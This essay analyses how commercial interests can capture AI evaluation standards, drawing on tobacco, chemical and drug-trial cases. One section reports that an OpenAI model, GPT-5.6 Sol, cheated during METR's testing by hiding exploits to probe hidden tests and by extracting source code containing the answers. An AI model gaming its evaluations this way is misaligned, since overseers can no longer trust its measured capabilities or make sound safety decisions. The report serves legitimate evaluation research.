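# How commercial interests can capture the shared standards of AI evaluation and safety testing

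## How AI models are tested and where the rules of testing come from

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their large language models before release and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Governments, customers and rival companies also read the results. Because nobody can test everything, testers rely on shared rules about what to test, under which conditions, and what result counts as safe enough. The companies whose models are tested help write many of these rules. Their involvement is useful because their engineers know the models better than almost anyone, but it also allows capture, in which a commercial interest shapes or preserves a rule in a way that makes the test reveal less than it should. People who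 follow the rule honestly then still get results that suit that interest.

### From the first test to the release decision

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain risk thresholds, which are the capability levels or test results at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

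Companies mostly write these thresholds in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical one. A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing its test results and safeguards. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

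Heron's testers have to turn a sentence like that into something they can measure. They might start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its common framework for comparison. One biology benchmark consists of virology questions with images. The testers can also give Heron long, multi-step tasks, ask experts to try to get dangerous help out of it (red-teaming), or run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

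Before testing Heron, the testers also have to fix the test conditions: how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use, how much time it has, how the prompt is worded, and what software runs it (the harness). Each of these can change the score. If Heron solves a certain kind of task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, then allowing ten attempts and counting any success raises its pass rate from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with no change to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, lists further conditions in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). These include how much reasoning effort the model spends on an answer, whether its safeguards are on, and which provider's servers it runs on.

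Small changes of this kind can reorder two models. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology benchmark to support the reasoning settings of newer models. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old one. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and gaps this small may well be noise, but a reader who saw only one version's scores would rank the models differently depending on the version.

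Anthropic then compares the scores with cut-offs. It considers a result notable if it is above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks, or at or above the human expert average of 0.221 on the benchmark with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the benchmark. Another test asks for DNA fragments that would slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. The model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's "low concern" level starts at ten out of ten. From these mixed results, Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the first threshold, and it applied the corresponding protections. The second threshold concerns novel weapons and depends on whether the model could stand in for one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged, without a deciding score, that it could not. It cited weak original ideas and poor strategic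 judgement, among other things, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

If Heron's results cause concern, the company can add filters, limit who gets access, or change the model, and then test again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this cycle of tests and fixes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. After the cycle, the company decides whether to release the model and publishes Heron's system card. The company does most of this work itself. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, with contributions from third-party evaluators. Some third-party evaluators are now starting to work inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

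### One model, three time horizons

The virology scores changed by a few hundredths. A scoring rule can change scores by much more, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as how long a model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. From the results, METR estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

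METR (2026) detected more cheating from the model Sol than from any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses strategies that the task forbids, to improve its result without solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and it published the result of each option.

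| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none stated; beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which favours counting the attempt as a failure. Someone worried about what a model could bring about in the world might count it as a success, because getting past the controls is also a relevant capability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide, so this option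 is less neutral than it looks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the scoring rule was not the only convention that affected the results.

Nobody alleges capture in this case. METR applied its usual rule, published the alternatives beside it and told readers not to rely on any of them. It is also unclear which figure would have suited OpenAI. A long horizon would help advertise the model as powerful, while a short one would keep it further from the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework. The case matters because it shows how much a result depends on the scoring rule, even when no one is trying to influence that rule. METR ultimately judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark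 scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Why testers need conventions

Testers could report every variant, as METR did, and let readers choose. This works for three scoring treatments but quickly becomes impractical, since five test conditions with three plausible settings each produce 243 versions of one result. Testers therefore have to choose the settings, and their results can be compared only if they make the same choices.

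At present, evaluators often make different choices about how to test a model. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

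Giving every model the same test doesn't always make the results comparable. The International Network separates the grading of answers from the way a model produces them. Grading should always be the same, but a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the prompt to it. A convention about prompts therefore has to start with the purpose of the test, which determines whether the prompts should be identical or tailored.

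Repeatability is a second reason for conventions. Another tester can rerun an evaluation only if the first tester recorded the settings. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic details, such as the prompt template or the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into the model's answers). Developers' own reports were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported, the developers had provided none of these details and the outside parties had provided 16.6% of them.

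Some conventions also guard against testers unintentionally misleading themselves. Testers who keep adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only for those questions. The International Network therefore tells them to adjust prompts on one part of the questions and report results only from another part, which they should not look at beforehand. The second part is typically 20% to 30% of the total, though this is a rule of thumb. The Network describes failing to keep the two parts separate as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

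An agreed test method also helps outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises. For example, Heron's developer might promise extra safeguards once the model can give "significant help" with a biological weapon. Without an agreed way to test for that, the developer can technically keep its promise but avoid adding the safeguards by allowing the model fewer attempts, using weaker prompts or raising the score that counts as significant help. This may not be deliberate, since each choice might look reasonable at the time. Whoever sets the agreed method therefore has considerable influence over what the promise requires.

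### Four layers of shared standards

Here, a shared standard is a rule about how to test that a community of testers treats as correct, whether or not it is written down. These rules fall into four layers, roughly from the least to the most binding.

1. Habits that testers copy from published papers and system cards. Developers and academic researchers work at this layer.
2. Joint documents on good practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, writes them with its member companies; METR and other evaluators write them for outside testers; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute write them on behalf of governments.
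3. Formal technical standards. In Europe the committees of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these to accompany the EU's AI Act.
4. Laws that point to any of the other three. Legislators write them and regulators apply them.

Testing habits spread for sensible reasons. The International Network advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to consider whether others have already reported results on it, since earlier results help them check and interpret their own. A benchmark therefore attracts users partly because others already use it. Test conditions spread in a similar way. When Anthropic compares its model with those of other developers, it generally takes the figures from the developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, so the comparison relies on whatever test conditions produced those figures.

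AI companies' own practices start to look like shared rules in their joint documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists papers on red-teaming, safety evaluations, risk thresholds and third-party assessments, starting in October 2023. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the core thresholds for cyber risk, based on discussions among experts from member firms. The Forum offers an earlier report on capability assessments as a "field-wide perspective", though the report refers mainly to member companies' practices. That description may be fair while a few companies build most of the leading models and run most of the tests, but it still generalizes from the Forum's members to the whole field.

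Evaluators have started to write their own rules. Several have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, which NPR describes as voluntary. Government guidance is also voluntary, and it is new. In January 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft guide to benchmark testing for comment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". It draws partly on CAISI's experience of evaluating models with leading US AI organisations. The International Network based its own guide, published in July, on NIST's draft.

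The third layer, documentary standards, is supposed to differ in kind from the first two. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) adopts NIST's definition of a documentary standard: an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which subject experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and governments often talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards in this sense, which gives the evaluations an authority they have not earned through such a process. In defence of current practice, the models change faster than a committee can meet, and NIST openly calls its practices preliminary. Both points seem right, but the evaluations still have not gone through that process. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic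 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Laws make some of these testing rules binding, mostly by drawing on existing benchmarks and practices. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for such models requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. To work out what that means for the number of attempts or the choice of prompt, a tester will probably consult existing non-binding guides and follow common practice.

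California's Senate Bill 53 borrows more directly. Under the provision METR quotes, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. Heron's developer would break the law if it ignored its own threshold, but the provision's wording still lets the developer decide where to set it.

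## A biased researcher and a captured standard

A developer that ignores its own risk threshold breaks a rule, while one that helps write a lenient threshold and then respects it does not, even though outsiders may end up just as badly informed. Philosophers of science have argued about this difference mostly with examples from toxicology and medicine, and their arguments apply to AI testing with few changes.

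### Bias as a broken convention

It is hard to define biased research simply as research that a financial interest has influenced, because many philosophers of science now doubt that anyone can do research free of outside values. If they are right, a definition that treats the influence of outside values as bias in itself would condemn almost all research. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, in *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), took this doubt seriously but argued that some research is still defective because of what its authors or sponsors preferred to find. He sets out much of the reasoning step by step in a German paper of the same year, *Die Objektivität der Wissenschaften als soziales Phänomen* ("The objectivity of the sciences as a social phenomenon").

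He starts from the two ways a test can go wrong. Researchers may accept a false claim or reject a true one. Philosophers call these inductive risks. More data can reduce both, but with a fixed amount of data, reducing one usually increases the other. A toxicologist who demands overwhelming evidence before calling a chemical harmful will rarely condemn a safe one, but will often clear a dangerous one.

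How much evidence the toxicologist should demand depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is a value judgement that statistics cannot settle. Wilholt rejects the view that an impartial scientist, caring only about truth, should treat both mistakes as equally bad. He argues that scientists look for significant truths and don't pursue all truths with equal effort. They put far more work into finding the Higgs boson than anyone puts into counting the daisies on a Danish island. The two possible answers to a question also rarely matter equally. For example, discovering that cold fusion worked would have been far more important than discovering that it didn't. Admitting only scientific values such as simplicity and explanatory power doesn't solve the problem, because these values are imprecise, conflict with one another, and are hard to separate from practical aims, as in Galileo's work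 on the telescope, which served both his astronomy and his income.

If there is no neutral balance between the two risks, a chemical company can say that it merely weighs them differently from its critics. Wilholt answers that research communities fix the balance by convention. Many fields call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. The figure could have been different, but it matters that everyone uses the same one, because readers can then judge a result without first investigating the author's values. Such conventions let researchers trust and build on results they have not checked themselves.

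Bias can then be defined without assuming a neutral point. Miguel Ohnesorge's *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (2020) quotes a definition of bias as "the infringement of an explicit or implicit conventional standard" of a research community to make a preferred result more likely.

Wilholt's example in the German paper is bisphenol A, an oestrogen-like chemical in some plastics. The dispute concerns low doses, such as those that can leak from the linings of food cans. In 2005 the biomedical researchers Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes compared the existing animal studies and found that 90% of the publicly funded ones reported significant effects of low doses, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Many of the industry studies used a strain of rat largely insensitive to oestrogen-like substances.

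The choice of rat made it more likely that a study would miss a real harm, but according to Wilholt, the convention the researchers broke was the requirement for a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to have the effect being tested. If the researchers had given some of the rats a well-understood oestrogenic substance, the weak response would have shown that the strain was unsuitable. Most of the industry studies had no positive control. In two cases, researchers ran one and then suppressed the result.

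The rats don't explain the whole gap. Reutlinger reports in *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?* that when vom Saal and Hughes excluded every study with the insensitive strain, 94 of 98 government-funded studies still found effects, while none of the eight remaining industry-funded studies did. Regulators also still disagree widely about the chemical itself. Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) count five official guidance values since 2006, which differ by a factor of 250,000. The case against the rat studies does not depend on who is right about the danger, because animals that barely respond to oestrogen cannot show whether the chemical is dangerous.

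Ohnesorge recounts two more of Wilholt's examples, in which the bias is harder to recognise. In a study with chemical-industry funding, the epidemiologist Richard Doll argued that brain cancers should be left out of the calculated death risk from vinyl chloride, because only one study had proposed that link and nobody had tested it independently. This looks like ordinary scientific caution. Drug companies sometimes test a new drug against a placebo when an effective treatment already exists. In both cases the researchers could defend their choice as a reasonable view of which mistakes to avoid, so Wilholt needs a convention to say what was wrong with it.

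Some philosophers reject Wilholt's starting point. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets such values into the justification of hypotheses must also accept some bias from funders as legitimate. Wilholt can reply that values may help to set a rule without entitling anyone to break it for a sponsor, but this reply only works where a rule exists. Gregor Betz, whose proposal Ohnesorge discusses, would have researchers report their uncertainty without giving a verdict. METR did something close to this when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good habit, but a company must still use the range of figures to decide whether to release the model.

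### When the convention is the problem

Ohnesorge keeps Wilholt's definition but argues that it misses a second way industry can damage research. A convention may itself be poor, and industry may have introduced or sustained it. He calls this structural industry bias.

Ohnesorge's main case is the system of drug trials. A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people, and only drugs that appear harmless in the first phase continue. Drawing on the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, he reports an estimate that companies leave 95% of their first-phase results unpublished. Each unpublished result is evidence about the harms of one molecule, and weaker evidence about the harms of similar molecules and of drugs in general. Without these results, researchers in later trials start out expecting too little harm. If companies published them, researchers would get better at detecting harms without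 getting worse at detecting benefits.

This matters because defenders of a convention can usually reply that a critic simply prefers a different balance of risks. Wilholt himself later argued that a method can become more reliable in one respect, or quicker to yield definite results, only by getting worse in another. Ohnesorge offers the unpublished trials as a counterexample. One can quibble with it, since companies lose some secrecy when they publish, and withholding results looks more like a legal privilege than a convention that researchers rely on. But he seems right that some rules are worse than an available alternative on any reasonable weighing of the two mistakes.

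Ohnesorge also explains why a convention can be sensible at first and indefensible later. Physicists once had to choose between mercury, air and alcohol for thermometers before they could tell which expanded most evenly with temperature, because checking this already requires a thermometer. They agreed on a standard, then tested the substances against one another, and evidence gradually replaced agreement as the reason for the choice. He concludes that agreement justifies a convention only provisionally. Researchers should defend conventions against people who break them for gain, and also test whether the conventions work.

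Wilholt's account alone gives no way to call a captured standard biased, because his definition of bias requires someone to break a convention. A researcher who follows a bad convention hasn't broken it, and neither has the company that benefits. The wrong person may even count as biased under this definition, since a critic who abandons the bad rule in the hope of exposing a danger is breaking a convention to make an expected result more likely.

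*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) discusses a similar case involving heart drugs in the 1980s. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death. Drug companies had products that suppressed these beats, and they organised a conference with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide whether approval would require evidence that the drugs reduced deaths or only that they reduced extra beats. The cardiologist who led the expert panel, Joel Morganroth, had support from several drug companies. According to a reconstruction by the philosopher Bennett Holman, which Leefmann assumes to be correct, Morganroth used his position to prevent critical discussion of whether suppressing the beats saved lives. The panel decided that a reduction in extra beats would be enough, and the FDA accepted that standard.

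Researchers who then ran trials by this standard could honestly report that the drugs worked, and doctors prescribed them widely. In a later trial of two of the drugs, researchers counted deaths. Of the 730 patients who took one of the two drugs, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo (3.0%).

There were respectable reasons for the panel's choice. A trial that measures deaths takes longer and costs more, and if the drug works, patients die while waiting for it. Counting deaths also provides little information about how a drug acts on the heart. An honest panel might have chosen to count extra beats for these reasons, so the choice alone does not prove capture.

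The simplest defense of Wilholt is that he defined bias and did not claim to list every defect in research. He acknowledged that interests can distort conventions too. Ohnesorge grants that this would save the definition, but Wilholt also justifies such standards in general by the coordination they provide, and a distorted standard coordinates people just as well as a good one.

Leefmann suggests a better answer. The trial researchers followed the agreed rule, but the panel that wrote it broke a more general norm, that experts should hear all positions and consider all the relevant evidence. Wilholt's defender can therefore fault the panel. This answer works less well for rules that no panel adopted, such as the many AI testing habits that testers copied from earlier papers. Leefmann also doubts that the norm of open discussion is merely a convention. We value it because claims that survive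 scrutiny from several perspectives are more likely to be true. If so, the defender no longer relies on convention alone and has moved some way towards Ohnesorge's view.

Wilholt's German paper contains material for a third answer. He says that conventions do little against a one-sidedness that a whole community shares, so he adds a second safeguard, which is a variety of approaches and researchers who criticise one another's work. In the bisphenol A case, researchers discovered the problem with the rats because other laboratories, mostly publicly funded, had used different animals. But a convention works by getting everyone to do the same thing, which leaves fewer deviating results to compare. Wilholt leaves open exactly how the two safeguards relate. This is the important question for a captured standard, because the more widely testers adopt the standard, the less likely anyone is to produce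 the result that would expose it.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose Heron, an imaginary AI model, completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and its developer has promised stronger safeguards if the test result reaches 50%. As in the earlier calculation, testers will report about 10% if the shared standard allows one attempt per task, and about 65% if it allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as completed when any of them succeeds. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards only under the ten-attempt rule.

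Suppose a tester wants to please the developer. The standard allows ten attempts, but she secretly runs one and reports 10%. This is researcher bias in Wilholt's sense. If the test has 100 tasks of this kind, a second tester who follows the standard will see Heron solve 65 of them, give or take about five. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so replication would expose her.

Another tester, working honestly under a one-attempt standard, also reports 10%. A second tester repeats his work and gets about 10%. After ten such repetitions, everyone can be confident that the figure lies within a couple of points of 10%. Replication has shown that the testers followed the rule and that the result is stable, but not whether one attempt was the right number. The growing agreement may make people less inclined to ask.

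The choice of rule also changes how capable a model must be to trigger the alarm. With ten attempts, the result reaches 50% once the model's success rate per attempt is about 6.7%, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is roughly one half. With one attempt, the rate has to be 50%. A model that succeeds 49% of the time would therefore pass the one-attempt test, although someone with ten attempts would succeed more than 99.8% of the time. The published alarm level is 50% in both cases, but going from ten attempts to one makes the success rate needed to reach it more than seven times as high.

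Whether the one-attempt rule is worse depends on what the test should measure. If a malicious user can easily retry and recognise a success, ten attempts come closer to the real danger. If each failure takes weeks of laboratory work or gets the user banned, one attempt may be closer. In both situations, however, one attempt per task hides whether Heron's successes are spread across the tasks or concentrated in a few. A score of 10% could mean that Heron has a one-in-ten chance on every task, or that it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would give about 65% in the first case and 10% in the second. Testers who run ten attempts and record each one can still publish the one-attempt figure, so the only drawback is the extra cost. Ohnesorge had this kind of improvement in mind.

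### Three conditions for capture

A shared standard is captured if it meets three conditions:

1. A commercial interest shaped the rule or keeps it in place.
2. People who follow the rule honestly get results that lean towards that interest.
3. The test reveals less of what it should reveal than it would under an alternative that testers could realistically use.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows why each is needed. Suppose academics decided years ago, when running models was expensive, to give a model one attempt at each task, and no company influenced the decision. The rule may now make companies look good and hide danger, but it is outdated rather than captured. It would become captured if testers tried to change it and companies blocked the change to protect their results. The definition therefore covers keeping a rule in place as well as writing it.

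Commercial influence can make a test worse for the public without biasing its results in the companies' favour. Suppose companies push for a test with only five tasks because it costs less to run. They save money and the results are poor, but the test will overstate the danger about as readily as it understates it. Which direction of bias would favour a company depends on how the result is used. A developer may want a high score on a coding benchmark that it advertises and a low score on a test for biological weapons, so identifying a bias in its favour requires first establishing what it gains from the result.

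The last condition, the requirement of a loss, distinguishes capture from expertise. Suppose a test for dangerous knowledge includes many questions that anyone could answer from a school textbook. A developer's biologists point this out, the testers remove the questions, and the developer's model now scores below the alarm level. Industry influenced the test and benefits from the new result, but the test has improved because a high score now indicates dangerous knowledge more reliably. Without the last condition, this would also count as capture.

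Reutlinger's work helps make the idea of a loss precise. He argues that biased research goes wrong when researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. Data support a hypothesis only if they make it more probable. Researchers who tested bisphenol A on rats that barely respond to oestrogen could expect to find no effect whether or not the chemical was harmful, so finding none was almost no evidence either way. Reutlinger quotes the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls such a test "no test at all".

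The same reasoning applies to Heron. Under the one-attempt rule, a model with a 10% success rate passes, and so does one with a 0.1% rate. Someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time with the first model and 1% of the time with the second. A reader who learns only that a model passed cannot tell which of the two it resembles, whereas the ten-attempt rule would separate them. The loss is how much less the reader learns from the one-attempt verdict than from the ten-attempt one.

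A loss is easiest to show when an alternative reveals more and sacrifices little besides money, or when the rule fails its stated purpose. Often neither is true. A stricter rule may catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones, and reasonable people will disagree about that tradeoff. In those cases, I think calling the standard "captured" overstates the case, and critics would do better to argue openly about values.

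### Neighbouring problems

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favor the interested party that paid for them. Vom Saal and Hughes detected it in the bisphenol A studies because publicly funded researchers got different results from industry-funded ones. Under a captured standard, a university team with no industry money would also report 10% for Heron. Comparing funded and independent studies would then show no gap, which a reader might take as proof that the funding had done no harm.

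Regulatory capture concerns public bodies and their rules. A regulator under industry's influence might leave a good test in place and never act on the results. Industry can also capture a test method before any regulator has taken an interest in it. The captured method becomes part of regulation when a law refers to it, and the regulator then enforces it in good faith.

Gaming defeats the purpose of a sound rule without changing the rule. For example, a developer might train its model on a benchmark's published answers, so that a high score no longer indicates skill. Testers can often respond within the existing rules, for instance by writing new questions. But if developers used their influence to stop testers from keeping any questions secret, the opportunity for gaming would become part of the standard itself.

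An honest mistake can produce the same rule as capture. Testers may have wrongly believed that extra attempts made little difference. For Leefmann, bias differs from error because it involves a practical interest, conscious or not, as well as a mistake. Since such motives are hard to observe, the difference usually becomes visible only later, when somebody points out the mistake.

### What would count as evidence

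The evidence has to bear on the three conditions, starting with the history of the rule. It helps to know who proposed the rule, who paid for the meeting and who set the agenda, but the rejected alternatives are often more informative than the names. In the heart-drug case, the panel had an obvious alternative, counting deaths, and according to Holman its leader stopped critics from pressing their doubts. A committee that tested several models with both one and ten attempts, published the scores and explained its choice would have left a very different record, even if all its members worked for AI companies.

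One rule that favours industry proves little, since it had to lean one way or the other. Eight disputed test conditions that all favour industry are hard to explain by chance. If each were independent and equally likely to lean either way, all eight would favour industry only once in 256 times. But the choices are not independent, because the same wish to save money can influence all of them. Fewer attempts, less time, fewer tools and simpler prompts all save money, and all tend to make a model look less capable. On a test for dangerous abilities, a tester with a tight budget will therefore often want the same settings as a developer who wants its model to look safe.

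If a government offers to pay for ten attempts and developers still object, expense was not their only reason. Tests where developers want high scores also provide evidence. A company that favours many attempts on the benchmarks it advertises but a single attempt on danger tests can't justify both choices by expense. It might have another reason, such as that customers can retry and banned users can't, but then it should be willing to state that reason and let others check it.

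The most telling evidence is probably how people respond to criticism that identifies a workable alternative and shows that it reveals more. Some publicly funded researchers also began with the insensitive rats, as Reutlinger notes, but they stopped once the problem was clear. Industry-funded researchers carried on and left out the controls that would have revealed the problem. Both groups had started with the same rats, so no one could have told them apart by that choice alone.

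Some delay in changing a criticized rule is normal. A new rule makes new results hard to compare with old ones, and a community that changed its methods after every complaint would lose the trust that Wilholt's conventions provide. There may also be more than one community. On bisphenol A, industry and government laboratories mostly follow formal guidelines for good laboratory practice, which the Food Packaging Forum contrasts with peer-reviewed academic research, so a criticism that convinces one group may not convince the other. Even after a year of objections, a rule is suspicious only if its defenders never answer them, or if they drop each reason for the rule as critics refute it but keep the rule.

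Industry authorship alone is weak evidence of capture because companies help to write good rules as well as bad ones. They have the models, the computing power and many of the engineers who know how to test AI systems. Suppose that one in five rules is captured, and that companies helped to write 90% of the captured rules and 80% of the sound ones. Learning that companies helped to write a rule then raises the probability of capture from 20% to about 22%. Suppose also that companies resist a demonstrated improvement in 60% of the captured cases and 10% of the sound ones. Learning of such resistance raises the probability from 20% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones will show the same contrast as long as companies help to write most rules. On the same figures, the probability falls to about 11% if no company employee helped to write the rule, which is some reassurance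 but does not rule out capture. Most of the harm in the heart-drug case came from a standard that many academic researchers had helped to choose.

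## How standards shift, by design and by selection

A company that would gain from a different test can campaign to change the testing rules. It can also fund researchers whose methods already suit it, until most of the field uses those methods. Both approaches take years to show their effects, and AI testing is young, so the most complete records come from tobacco, chemicals and medicine.

### A threshold for second-hand smoke

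Epidemiologists often compare the rate of illness among people exposed to a substance with the rate among people who were not. They call the ratio of the first rate to the second the relative risk. If 20 in 1,000 exposed people and 10 in 1,000 unexposed people develop a disease, the relative risk is 2. If exposure makes no difference, it is 1.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, began a large European study of second-hand smoke in 1988 and published it in 1998. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that the risk of lung cancer was 16% higher for non-smokers married to smokers and 17% higher for non-smokers exposed to smoke at work (relative risks of 1.16 and 1.17). On its own, the study could not rule out chance at the usual 5% level. But a small relative risk can mean many deaths when millions of people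 are exposed. *Second hand smoke and risk assessment*, by Hirschhorn and Bialous, cites an estimate that second-hand smoke causes more than 50,000 deaths a year in the United States.

Philip Morris wanted European officials to disregard any relative risk below 2 as too weak to justify action. Under that rule, officials would have disregarded evidence on second-hand smoke unless it showed at least a 100% increase in the risk of lung cancer, about six times the increase that IARC found. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz (2001) reconstructed the campaign from internal industry documents in *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”*. They concluded that the company's version of "good epidemiological practices" would have made it impossible to find that second-hand smoke causes disease.

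The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, drafted the first version of these practices, and Philip Morris adapted it. Chemical companies had reason to want such rules, since many pollutants also raise the risk of disease by much less than 100%.

In an Italian advertisement in June 1996, Philip Morris Europe (1996) urged readers to keep a sense of proportion about second-hand smoke. It quoted the US National Cancer Institute, which considered relative risks below 2 small and usually hard to interpret, because chance, statistical distortions or hidden differences between the groups could produce them. The institute's caution is reasonable, because people who live with smokers may also eat differently or earn less, and a modest difference of that kind could produce a relative risk of 1.16 but hardly one of 10.

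At a relative risk of 2, half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure. A court deciding whether smoke probably caused one person's cancer might therefore care whether the figure is above or below 2. But 2 has no special significance when a health ministry estimates how many people would fall ill across the whole population.

Advice to interpret small effects carefully also differs greatly from a rule to ignore them. Suppose ten studies the size of IARC's all found a relative risk of 1.16. Together they would have a margin of error about a third as wide, narrow enough to rule out chance. Researchers could then look for hidden differences between the groups, check whether heavier exposure brought more disease, and compare the results with evidence from animals and from the chemistry of smoke. All ten studies would still fall below the threshold and be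 discarded, and if the true figure is 1.16, more evidence will not raise it to 2. An official who followed the rule honestly would learn less than one who weighed all the research, and the error would always favour the product's seller.

### The people behind the campaign

The tobacco industry had a lot to lose from smoking bans. Hirschhorn and Bialous quote a Philip Morris official who noted in 1994 that the share of smokers who quit rose from 5% to 21% when they worked in smoke-free places. According to another company document, smoking bans cost manufacturers more than a billion dollars a year in profits.

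British American Tobacco considered a related approach in Europe, where it wanted the law to require "structured risk assessment" under strict rules about which studies counted. In a 1995 document quoted in Bero's chapter, the company wrote that such a law would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" based on claims about risk. This is unusually direct evidence that managers chose a rule of method to prevent a conclusion they didn't want.

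Philip Morris mostly kept its name out of the discussion. According to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), seminars on good epidemiological practices took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. They seemed independent, but all were connected to Philip Morris. Other industries took part and the programmes covered other health questions, so a participant could easily have mistaken a seminar for an ordinary professional debate.

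One of the advocates was Thorne Auchter, a former head of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He ran the Institute for Regulatory Policy, which Philip Morris was paying $25,000 a month in 1993. The next year he submitted a ten-page statement on the need for good epidemiological practices to an OSHA public meeting. Hirschhorn and Bialous found no disclosure of his income in it. The officials who read it could still have judged its arguments on their merits, but they had no reason to ask who would benefit from the proposed rules.

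The campaign also had critics inside the company. In April 1998 Ted Sanders, a Philip Morris scientist in Switzerland, described its history to his superior in a memo that SourceWatch's *GEP (SGDoc 1998)* reproduces. SourceWatch is a wiki whose commentary is openly hostile to the industry, but the memo is evidence against a smooth and successful plot. Sanders recalled that the Corporate Affairs department liked the idea because it expected the code to ignore relative risks below 2. "No epidemiological organization would agree to this," he wrote, adding that by then even Corporate Affairs knew it.

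The project continued without the threshold. A group of companies in France, led by an epidemiologist at Dow Chemical, wrote a code that Sanders thought excellent. A lawyer working for Philip Morris tried to persuade the association of French-speaking epidemiologists to adopt it. The programme cost about $300,000 in 1997.

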